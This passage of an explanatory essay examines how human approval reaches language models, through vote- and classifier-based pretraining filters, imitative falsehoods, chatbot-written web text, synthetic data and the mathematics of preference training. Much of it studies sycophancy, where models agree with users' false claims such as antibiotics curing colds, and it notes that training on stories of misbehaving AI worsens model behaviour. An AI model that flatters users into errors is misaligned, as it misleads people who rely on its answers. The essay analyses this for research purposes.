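GPT-3's training covered WebText2 almost three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Reddit's votes therefore influenced the training data in two ways, through the filter and through the extra weight on pages that Reddit users had picked.

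*The Pile* (2021), an open training set from the research group EleutherAI, relied on those votes even more. Its web filter used only upvoted Reddit links as examples of good text, but it had a more lenient $\alpha$ of 3 and kept about 24% of the pages. Baack lists the resulting collection among the few filtered versions of Common Crawl that developers often reuse.

### Encyclopedia editors, forum voters and a model as grader

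Other developers measured how closely web pages resemble Wikipedia. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019) uses small language models trained on Wikipedia, one for each of 48 languages, to calculate how predictable a page's text is. It then sorts the pages in each language into three equal groups by predictability. The ranking therefore depends on text that Wikipedia's editors have accepted. Those editors can ask for evidence before they accept a claim about antibiotics, but a web page can get into the most predictable group just by sounding like an encyclopedia.

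*DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of filter and got the best results from a simple classifier. Half of the classifier's examples of good text were instructions paired with responses, and the rest came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest. *GneissWeb* (2025), which reuses this classifier for another web corpus, specifies that the ELI5 examples were high-scoring posts.

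The ELI5 votes come closest of these signals to preference training, because laypeople voted on answers to questions. The voters also faced Goldman's novice/expert problem. Someone who has to ask why antibiotics don't work on colds can judge whether an explanation is clear, but often not whether it is right. The classifier then applied the voters' preferences to the wider web by picking out documents with similar wording.

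A language model can also do the grading. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Meta's Llama 3 70B graded a sample of documents from 0 to 5 against written criteria, and a smaller classifier was then trained to predict its grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score, which is meant to measure educational value, enough to get it past a filter based on such grades. If the grader is an assistant that has been through preference training, its grades may also partly reflect what earlier evaluators liked, and those evaluators would then have some influence on the next model's pretraining.

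### Recent recipes choose text by its effect on test scores

Current recipes still use such classifiers, but developers increasingly check them against the results of training. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, combined several classifiers to sort Common Crawl into 20 buckets. To compare the buckets, the team took a model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained copies of it on 50 billion more, with 34% of the new text coming from the bucket being tested. On average across 13 tasks, the top bucket scored far higher than the others, while buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed. NVIDIA used these results to help decide which buckets to label as high quality.

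NVIDIA's later model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained only on web text labeled medium quality or better. After training had begun, its developers found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translated documents, including advertisements and everyday conversations. A high score can therefore be a mistake that reflects neither popularity nor quality.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes models small enough for phones, adds a test of the examples of good text used to train the filter. The developers first check whether training a language model on the candidates improves its performance. The candidates include ELI5 and pages that a language model scored above 4. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) likewise describes a design based mainly on experiments with each filtering step. For the mid-training of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of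 about 2.2 trillion, and ran many small experiments to look for datasets that would improve particular abilities.

In these recipes, the final choice of text depends on a set of tests. Most of the tests have correct answers, so choosing text this way favors accuracy more than charm. But it still carries the same risk as teaching to the calculus exam at the Air Force Academy.

All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. Baack found that by 2024 leading companies had increasingly stopped publishing theirs, citing competition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. These companies' filters may have been better or worse than the public ones.

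### Selection and incentive

Approval can influence a model through selection, by deciding which texts the model trains on, or through an incentive, when training rewards the model for winning approval. Everything described so far in this section is selection, while preference training creates an incentive.

Suppose the web has 10,000 pages about antibiotics and colds, of which 9,000 are correct and 1,000 repeat the popular error that antibiotics help. A developer keeps only pages with at least 3 votes. The mistaken pages usually include an encouraging story of recovery, so 40% of them get enough votes, compared with 20% of the correct pages. The corpus now has 400 mistaken pages and 1,800 correct ones, so mistaken pages have risen from 10% to about 18% of the total.

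In general, if the error's share is $e$ before filtering and $e'$ afterwards, then

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'}=k\cdot\frac{e}{1-e},\qquad k=\frac{\text{share of mistaken pages kept}}{\text{share of correct pages kept}}$$

In the example, $k$ is 2. If voters preferred the correct pages by the same margin, $k$ would be one half and the error's share would fall to about 5%. A stricter threshold changes that share only if it changes $k$. A filter that keeps 4% of mistaken pages and 2% of correct ones lets through a tenth as much text, but the error's share is still 18%.

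Now suppose that the same people rate a model's answers, approving of the error 40% of the time and of the truth 20% of the time, and that training rewards approval. A model that repeats the error in 18% of its answers gets approval about 24% of the time. Its approval rises as it repeats the error more often, reaching 40% if it always does. Selection multiplies the odds of the error once, whereas rewarding approval keeps increasing them for as long as training continues and nothing counteracts the reward. Ten rounds of the vote filter would have a comparable effect, taking the error from 10% to 99%.

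GPT-3's pretraining text went through several rounds of selection. The crawler favored well-connected sites, a filter favored text that resembled approved text, and OpenAI then gave extra weight to text from upvoted links. If each step makes an error more common, the increases multiply. But a few modest increases still amount to much weaker selection than thousands of updates toward whatever evaluators prefer.

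Selection also leaves the text of the surviving pages unchanged. A model trained on the filtered corpus learns to predict both hospital leaflets explaining that antibiotics don't treat colds and forum stories claiming that they do. Later training can still bring out the correct information. An incentive, by contrast, changes the model's own answers to users.

So the independence claim is false in its strict form, because votes, links and editors' choices have all affected what models learned. A weaker form still holds, because the Reddit users of 2017 were not rating a chatbot, and their votes could not teach a model what pleases the particular person it is talking to. They could only tilt the whole corpus toward what they liked. If later users like the same things, the effect is like that of the medical school that taught the welcome answer to some questions. The size of the problem depends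 on $k$, and there is some evidence about its value.

### Do votes favor good pages?

Earlier votes on a comment influence later ones. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers assigned votes at random to separate the effect of earlier ratings from that of a comment's quality. The next person to see a comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely to rate it favorably, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial negative ratings had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), a co-author, concludes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that a high rating does not necessarily imply high quality.

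MIT News reported that positive ratings led to more positive ratings for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics, information technology or general news.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, the source of WebText's votes. Across 93,019 posts, a single random up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a random down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an up-vote did not significantly raise the average score, but a down-vote cut it by 37%. WebText used votes on posts and required at least 3 karma, so one early vote could easily have decided whether a page was included.

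Random early votes are less harmful than they look, because they help correct and mistaken pages equally. They make votes a noisier guide to quality and bring $k$ closer to 1, where the filter doesn't change the error's share. $k$ rises above 1 only if mistaken pages have some appeal that correct ones lack. There are signs that this happens. Gururangan and colleagues cite research which found that viral content tends to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, and the Reddit comments that bothered Zhou and colleagues won their votes by being witty. Neither finding measures how often the popular pages were false.

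Popularity can also track quality. Haldar, in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, cites an experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts with an artificial music market, in which listeners could see what others had chosen. Luck had a large influence on which songs became hits, but "the best songs never do very badly", and the worst never did extremely well. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among listeners who chose independently. That is a sensible measure for music, since there is little more to a good song than people liking it. But a medical page can be a favorite with every independent reader and still be wrong, so the experiment shows that herding doesn't completely override people's own judgments, not that those judgments are correct.

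For pretraining, the better defense of votes is that they only have to improve on the raw web. Much of the raw web consists of menus, error messages, duplicate text and spam, and few people recommend such pages to each other. A low threshold like WebText's could remove much of this junk even if voters were very bad at telling good medicine from bad. Muchnik's co-author Sinan Aral made a similar point about crowds in general when he told MIT News that their message was to design collective ratings more carefully, not to do away with them.

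### What the classifiers favor

Gururangan and colleagues studied how a classifier, rather than votes, selects text. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and neighborhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

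Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Scoring these pieces lower might help in selecting text about antibiotics, since cheering stories of recovery are usually in the first person, but it would also count against a nurse who writes about what she has seen.

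Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the score tracks accuracy by comparing 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability with 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference in the scores (p = 0.085). With so many articles, the test would very likely have detected a large difference, so $k$ was probably close to 1 for this kind of error. However, the ratings applied to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories. The test also left out the spam and boilerplate that the filter mainly exists to remove. It does show that a filter built on upvoted links, Wikipedia and books did not separate careful journalism from careless journalism, which is written in the same style.

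The filter's scores matched human graders only slightly better, correlating at just 0.12 with examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the marks did. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored high, and essays on whether to travel in a group, which invited personal stories, scored low.

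### What filtering does to a model's abilities

Filters improve scores on tests of knowledge even if they can't recognize accuracy, and Gao's experiments help explain why. Gao used a classifier whose good examples were upvoted Reddit links to filter Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding from 41% to 93% of it. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each level and tested it on 13 tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy first rose and then fell.

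Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. A strict filter keeps the pages that most resemble the good examples on the surface and discards other valuable text along with the junk. To check this, Gao measured how much of each training set resembled abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The share dropped as filtering became stricter, and accuracy on a test of questions about medical research fell abruptly soon afterwards. Reddit users had seldom linked to medical papers, so the classifier rated this unfamiliar kind of writing as bad.

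GPT-3's filter discarded more than any of Gao's, though it may have scored medical text higher because its examples of good text also included Wikipedia and books. Gao expected the best threshold to vary by classifier and task.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that much of the benefit of filtering seems to come from removing bad text. A classifier of this type compares a page with both the good examples and the bulk of the web, so a page can score high just by being very unlike the bulk. Models trained on the pages that a filter picked sometimes did better than models trained directly on the good examples, even when there were plenty of good examples. That should not happen if the filter worked by finding copies of the good examples.

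When the filter is lenient, it matters less whose approval defined the good examples, because nearly any collection of readable pages will differ from menus and spam, whether Reddit users or encyclopedia editors chose it. A strict filter also rejects some decent pages. A research abstract and a popular article about antibiotics may both be accurate, and which one the model trains on then depends on whose preferences the classifier learned.

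## What the pretraining text was written for, and how much of it comes from chatbots

Nearly every page that gets through the filters was written for an audience other than the users of a future chatbot, but its writer was often trying to please somebody. A hospital leaflet is written to reassure worried parents, a vitamin company's blog to sell vitamins, and a forum reply to keep the thread friendly. A model that learns to predict this text picks up the writers' errors and manners along with their facts.

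The loss function shows why. Suppose a sentence about colds can end in two ways, and a share $q$ of the training documents end it by claiming that antibiotics help. If the model gives that ending a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=q$, so the best possible predictor makes the error as often as its documents do. A larger network with more training brings $p$ closer to $q$, which may be far from zero.

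### Imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such errors imitative falsehoods. These are false answers that have a high likelihood on the text the model trained on, so pretraining itself encourages them. GPT-3 made a different kind of error, due to ordinary incompetence, when it was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A better imitator of human text should make fewer mistakes like that, but it should be more likely to repeat imitative falsehoods, such as the warning that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

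To measure the problem, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One of GPT-3's answers was that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The most truthful model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, so evasive answers could raise a model's score.

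Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that mirrors reflect light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The scores are low partly because Lin and colleagues threw out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. But they never used GPT-Neo/J to choose questions, and its larger versions also scored lower. Rewording the questions made little difference, but when they turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each, larger models did better than smaller ones. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from what people write about these subjects, not from how the questions are phrased.

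### What became of the scaling result

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later survey of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributed the TruthfulQA result to unwanted imitation of the training data. Such declines do not always continue as models grow. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, on ten other tasks of this kind. On average, performance fell with size and then rose again.

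Something similar seems to have happened with truthfulness. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared public test scores for 63 base models. Among eight Pythia models, TruthfulQA scores fell as commonsense reasoning scores rose, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The size at which this change occurred ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which were trained on more carefully curated text, showed no decline in truthfulness scores at any size Amin examined. Size can't be the whole explanation, and better text probably helped too, because GPT-3 still did badly in 2021 with 175 billion parameters, far above all these sizes.

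The scores warrant some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested more directly whether models track what is true or what sounds true. They showed a model obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked it to label surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. They ran this test at many points in the pretraining of two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus. Success rose and fell abruptly throughout, while scores on common tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed stable.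 On a related test with misleading arithmetic examples, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went from 81% to 0% and back to about 82% within 40 billion tokens. The model could presumably subtract the whole time, but it switched between doing the subtraction and copying a pattern in the examples. So a model can have an ability without reliably using it, even before anyone rates its answers.

Pretraining may have some tendency to favor the truth, but probably a weak one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability $c$ that the model gave to the correct solution with the probabilities $f_1,\ldots,f_n$ that it gave to all the errors the generator could have produced. The correct solution's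 share of the total is

$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+\cdots+f_n}$$

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59%, though smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When a single false rule generated the errors for each type of problem, a model of the same size scored 49%. In one variant with a different false rule, the correct solution got about 56%, so a model can sometimes favor the truth even when the errors are consistent.

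Popular misconceptions resemble the false rule more than the random errors. People who believe that antibiotics cure colds all make the same mistake, which a model can easily predict.

### Whose education the model received

Owain Evans, who co-wrote TruthfulQA, has offered an explanation, parts of which Evans calls speculative, for why finished assistants answer most factual questions correctly even though the pretraining text contains so many errors. On this account, a model that answers immediately, without writing out any reasoning, usually hasn't weighed the evidence and draws on answers that people gave in its pretraining documents. It draws more on documents that are relevant to the question and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers during fine-tuning. When a model reasons in writing first, that reasoning is more likely to determine the answer.

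A simplified version of the first case treats the answer as a weighted vote. Let $q_k$ be the share of documents of type $k$ that contain the error, and let $w_k$ be the weight that the model gives to that type when it answers, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$P(\text{error})=\sum_k w_k q_k$$

Suppose 1% of hospital leaflets and 40% of forum threads say that antibiotics help with colds. A base model that weights the two equally repeats this error 20.5% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the leaflets' weight to 95%, the rate falls to about 3%, even though the model has learned no new medicine. This is elicitation, and it fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well.

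Evans likens the process to averaging many people's forecasts. The average can beat most of the individual forecasters, but it fails when nearly all of them share a bias. Krestnikov's results are consistent with this, since scattered errors are outvoted more easily than shared ones. Evans also warns that voting can't be the whole explanation, because models can solve arithmetic problems that appear in none of their training documents.

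On this account, the people who wrote the text were the ones who got the education. Researchers ran the trials, the author of a leaflet read the results, and the model learned what leaflets contain. A lot of human knowledge is also secondhand. Evans points out that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem without having worked through the proof.

A model also differs from a doctor because evaluators can affect which of its pretraining documents it draws on, even though those documents were written earlier and didn't depend on the evaluators' tastes. Patients have no similar way to decide, years after a doctor's training, which lecturers will influence the doctor most. If evaluators reward answers that read like hospital leaflets, the model will draw more on leaflets, and if they prefer the warmth of a forum story, it will draw more on forums, including their errors.

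### Chatbots as authors of the web

Since late 2022, people have used chatbots to help write web pages, and many of those chatbots have been through preference training. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how common AI text is in a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages. They used two AI detectors and corrected for false positives and false negatives. By August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

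| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---:|
| All pages with enough text to test | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most central position in the web's links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least central position | 27.5% |

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They used one of the same detectors on English pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. They did not correct this figure for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT, the share was more than a third. However, according to Pew's description of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication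 date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

How much chatbot text a model sees in pretraining depends on when its developers collected the training data and how they filtered it. The web text for Olmo 3 comes from 104 crawls ending in December 2024, many of which predate ChatGPT. But Ettinger and colleagues trained the quality filter for that text partly on UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, as examples of good text. Such a filter may give higher scores to web pages that sound like a chatbot.

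Chatbot-written text need not make the pretraining data less accurate. Suppose 10% of human-written pages about colds wrongly recommend antibiotics, but only 3% of chatbot-written pages do. If chatbots write 24% of the pages, the overall error rate falls to about 8.3%. The next model would then learn from more accurate text, but that text would be less independent of its audience, because earlier evaluators had influenced what the chatbots wrote.

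### Text that developers order from models

Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of training. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model that already follows instructions rewrites a web page in a more useful form. NVIDIA, for example, rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC collection.

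Niklaus and colleagues compared ways of rephrasing text by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half rephrased and half original. Four formats beat the best ordinary web collection, which averaged 13.77 across 12 tests. Mathematics problems averaged 15.31, tables 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. Making the rewriting model larger than about a billion parameters helped little or not at all. The team then released 486 billion tokens of rephrased text.

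These formats are close to what people ask a chatbot for. Rewriting should preserve most of the facts, but it turns a nurse's blog post about a winter on the ward into a tidy set of questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues tested their models on knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Those tests would not show whether the models also picked up the rewriter's tendency to please.

A data supplier used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from Arcee. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing web pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives "enhancing pedagogical tone" as one example of the changes. The full training mix held 20 trillion tokens, so if all the generated text was included, models wrote about 40% of the mix.

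Mid-training text is even closer to an assistant's work. Ettinger and colleagues saved question-and-answer and chat data for stages after Olmo 3's main pretraining, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training mix for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, included 17 billion tokens of instruction data and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics. Two finished assistants, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote several of the mathematics datasets.

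### Why a recent base model is not a clean sample

Synthetic data lets approval affect the writing itself, unlike votes and filters. Evaluators reward one model for a certain way of answering, that model writes documents, and the next model learns to predict them. The new model can learn that way of answering by imitation, even though no evaluator has rated its own answers. Similarly, a medical student could pick up a people-pleasing manner from a lecturer whose income depends on patient reviews.

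*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much sycophancy each training stage's text contains. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity in each of three open models that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing. It then measures how strongly samples of training text produce that pattern, with zero as the average for each model's training data. Pretraining text scored lowest for all three models. For Olmo 3, it scored −0.077, compared with −0.021 for mid-training text and +0.052 for SFT text. For SmolLM3, a small open model, pretraining text scored −0.069, while mid-training text scored +0.020, close to SFT text at +0.025.

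Ordinary documents seldom address a user with opinions to agree with, so format may account for part of the difference. Even so, judging by the scores, most pretraining text seems far less sycophantic than an assistant's training examples, and mid-training seems to narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues add that frontier models, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. The researchers could not trace that influence because the companies don't publish their full training recipes.

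If a base model has already learned some of an earlier chatbot's habits, comparing it with the assistant built from it understates what approval has contributed overall. A cleaner starting point would be a model trained only on text that predates ChatGPT, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before mid-training. Wen and colleagues used checkpoints from before mid-training for a different reason: they wanted every checkpoint to have trained on the same random mix of text. Such a checkpoint is still affected by whatever chatbot text and filtering went into the main stage.

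### Putting judgments into pretraining on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately combined learning from text with learning from judgments during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used automatic scorers to rate pieces of pretraining text for toxicity, personal information or, in computer code, poor style. The best of the methods they compared, conditional training, kept all the text but put a marker before each piece to show whether it had scored well or badly. After training, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the model's abilities, and it worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

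Conditional training keeps the bad text and labels it as bad, much as a medical lecture might describe quack remedies and label them as quackery. The student learns both what people believe and what to think of it. Developers can therefore add judgments to pretraining without removing knowledge, provided that the labels are right.

*Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, applied similar ideas on a larger scale. The researchers had GPT-4, itself an approval-trained model, label 10,000 examples, then used those labels to train a safety classifier that filtered 600 billion tokens. They also generated 100 billion tokens that put harmful web material into a safer context, and tagged harmful passages. Attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, with no loss on general tests.

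In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Tice and colleagues' result supports one part of the comparison with human education, since a disposition acquired early survived later training. But it counts against treating pretraining as independent of the developers. These models' behavior changed without anyone rating their answers, so developers who want an agreeable assistant could add text that teaches agreeableness to the pretraining data. A base model with no further training would then not show what the model would have been like without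 the developers' influence.

### Models as witnesses

Shared pretraining text also makes models' errors similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but large, accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

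Shared text is a plausible reason that different models make the same mistakes, though tempting wrong answers would also lead independent test-takers to the same mistake. Different developers do use much of the same material. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which come from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection. That collection includes data in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so material that one company prepared for training assistants goes into another developer's base model.

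By Goldman's principle, agreement between such models should count for less than agreement between independent experts. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, with both wrong on 12% of all questions and choosing the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right only about 91% of the time. The second model still helps, but the error rate among agreed answers is more than four times what it would be if the models' errors were independent. If one of the models serves as the evaluator in the other's preference training, it will also tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

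## The mathematics of training a pretrained model on approval

Before preference training, the model gives some probability to every possible answer to a question. Training then raises the probability of the answers that evaluators like. The standard objective for this training has an exact solution, which shows how much the trained model's probabilities still depend on the original ones.

### The objective and its solution

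Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold." The model can agree or correct the user. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers often assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often evaluators prefer one answer to the other:

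$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)}$$

A gap of 0 means that evaluators choose each answer half the time, and a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

Training for the highest score alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would be to always give the single top-scoring answer, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. The model would lose its variety, and its probabilities would no longer show how uncertain it was. The penalty for straying from the starting model, usually the SFT model, prevents this. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximize

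$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$ and is zero if they are identical. A larger $\beta$ increases the optimization pressure by weakening the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this notation. Many other papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.

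To solve the problem, rewrite $r(y)$ as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\exp(\beta r(y))$ and combine the two sums:

$$J(\pi)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\exp(\beta r(y))}$$

The product in the denominator does not generally add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(\beta r(y))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\exp(\beta r(y))$$

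Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Training on approval reweights the probabilities a model learned in earlier training. In the ideal model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO aims for the same solution, which also applies to RLVR according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

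The formula makes the retention claim precise. If evaluators score two answers equally, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, so the model keeps every distinction that evaluators don't care about. The distinctions they do care about are recoverable too, because anyone who knew the scores could divide out their effect and get the starting model back. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, which matters for whether reinforcement learning can teach new abilities. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a model will express what it retains, so a model can keep the correct answer about antibiotics among its possible replies and hardly ever give it.

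### When approval makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues used this solution to work out when preference training increases sycophancy. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Their main theorem gives the change in the average of $g$, which is the change in how often the model agrees:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\exp(\beta r)\big)$$

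The covariance is positive if agreement and high reward tend to occur together among the starting model's answers. The theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, including length or politeness. A feature can increase even if evaluators don't want it for its own sake. For example, agreement will increase if agreeing answers happen to be warmer and evaluators like warmth.

For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, the change becomes

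$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the starting model's chance of agreeing, $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ among agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average among corrections. When $\beta$ is small, this is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference in mean reward. Under light pressure, then, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

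When $\beta$ is larger, average scores can be a poor guide to what training favors, because the exponential gives great weight to the few highest scores. The following numbers illustrate a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1. Most corrections are curt and score 0, but one in twenty is so clear and kind that it scores 3, so corrections average only 0.15. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, a $\beta$ of 1 raises that to 37%, but a $\beta$ of 3 lowers it to 2%, because training makes the excellent corrections much more common. Training can also increase agreement when corrections have the higher average, if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

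### From evaluators' choices to a reward for agreement

Optimization increases a bias in the reward but does not create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the evaluators. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can show which kind evaluators prefer. For each such pair, the preference is measured by the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing answer, which are 0 if they choose it half the time and 1 if they choose it 73% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the evaluators correctly and the reward model has unlimited data. When the Bradley-Terry model fits less well, a bias toward agreement still carries over to the reward if it is large compared with the error in the fit.

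The learned reward can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

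Evaluators might favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the shared-mistake problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. For example, someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds would ask a question that assumes it, then mark down an answer that corrects them. GPT-4o's rewards included ratings of this kind, since users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies to their own messages.

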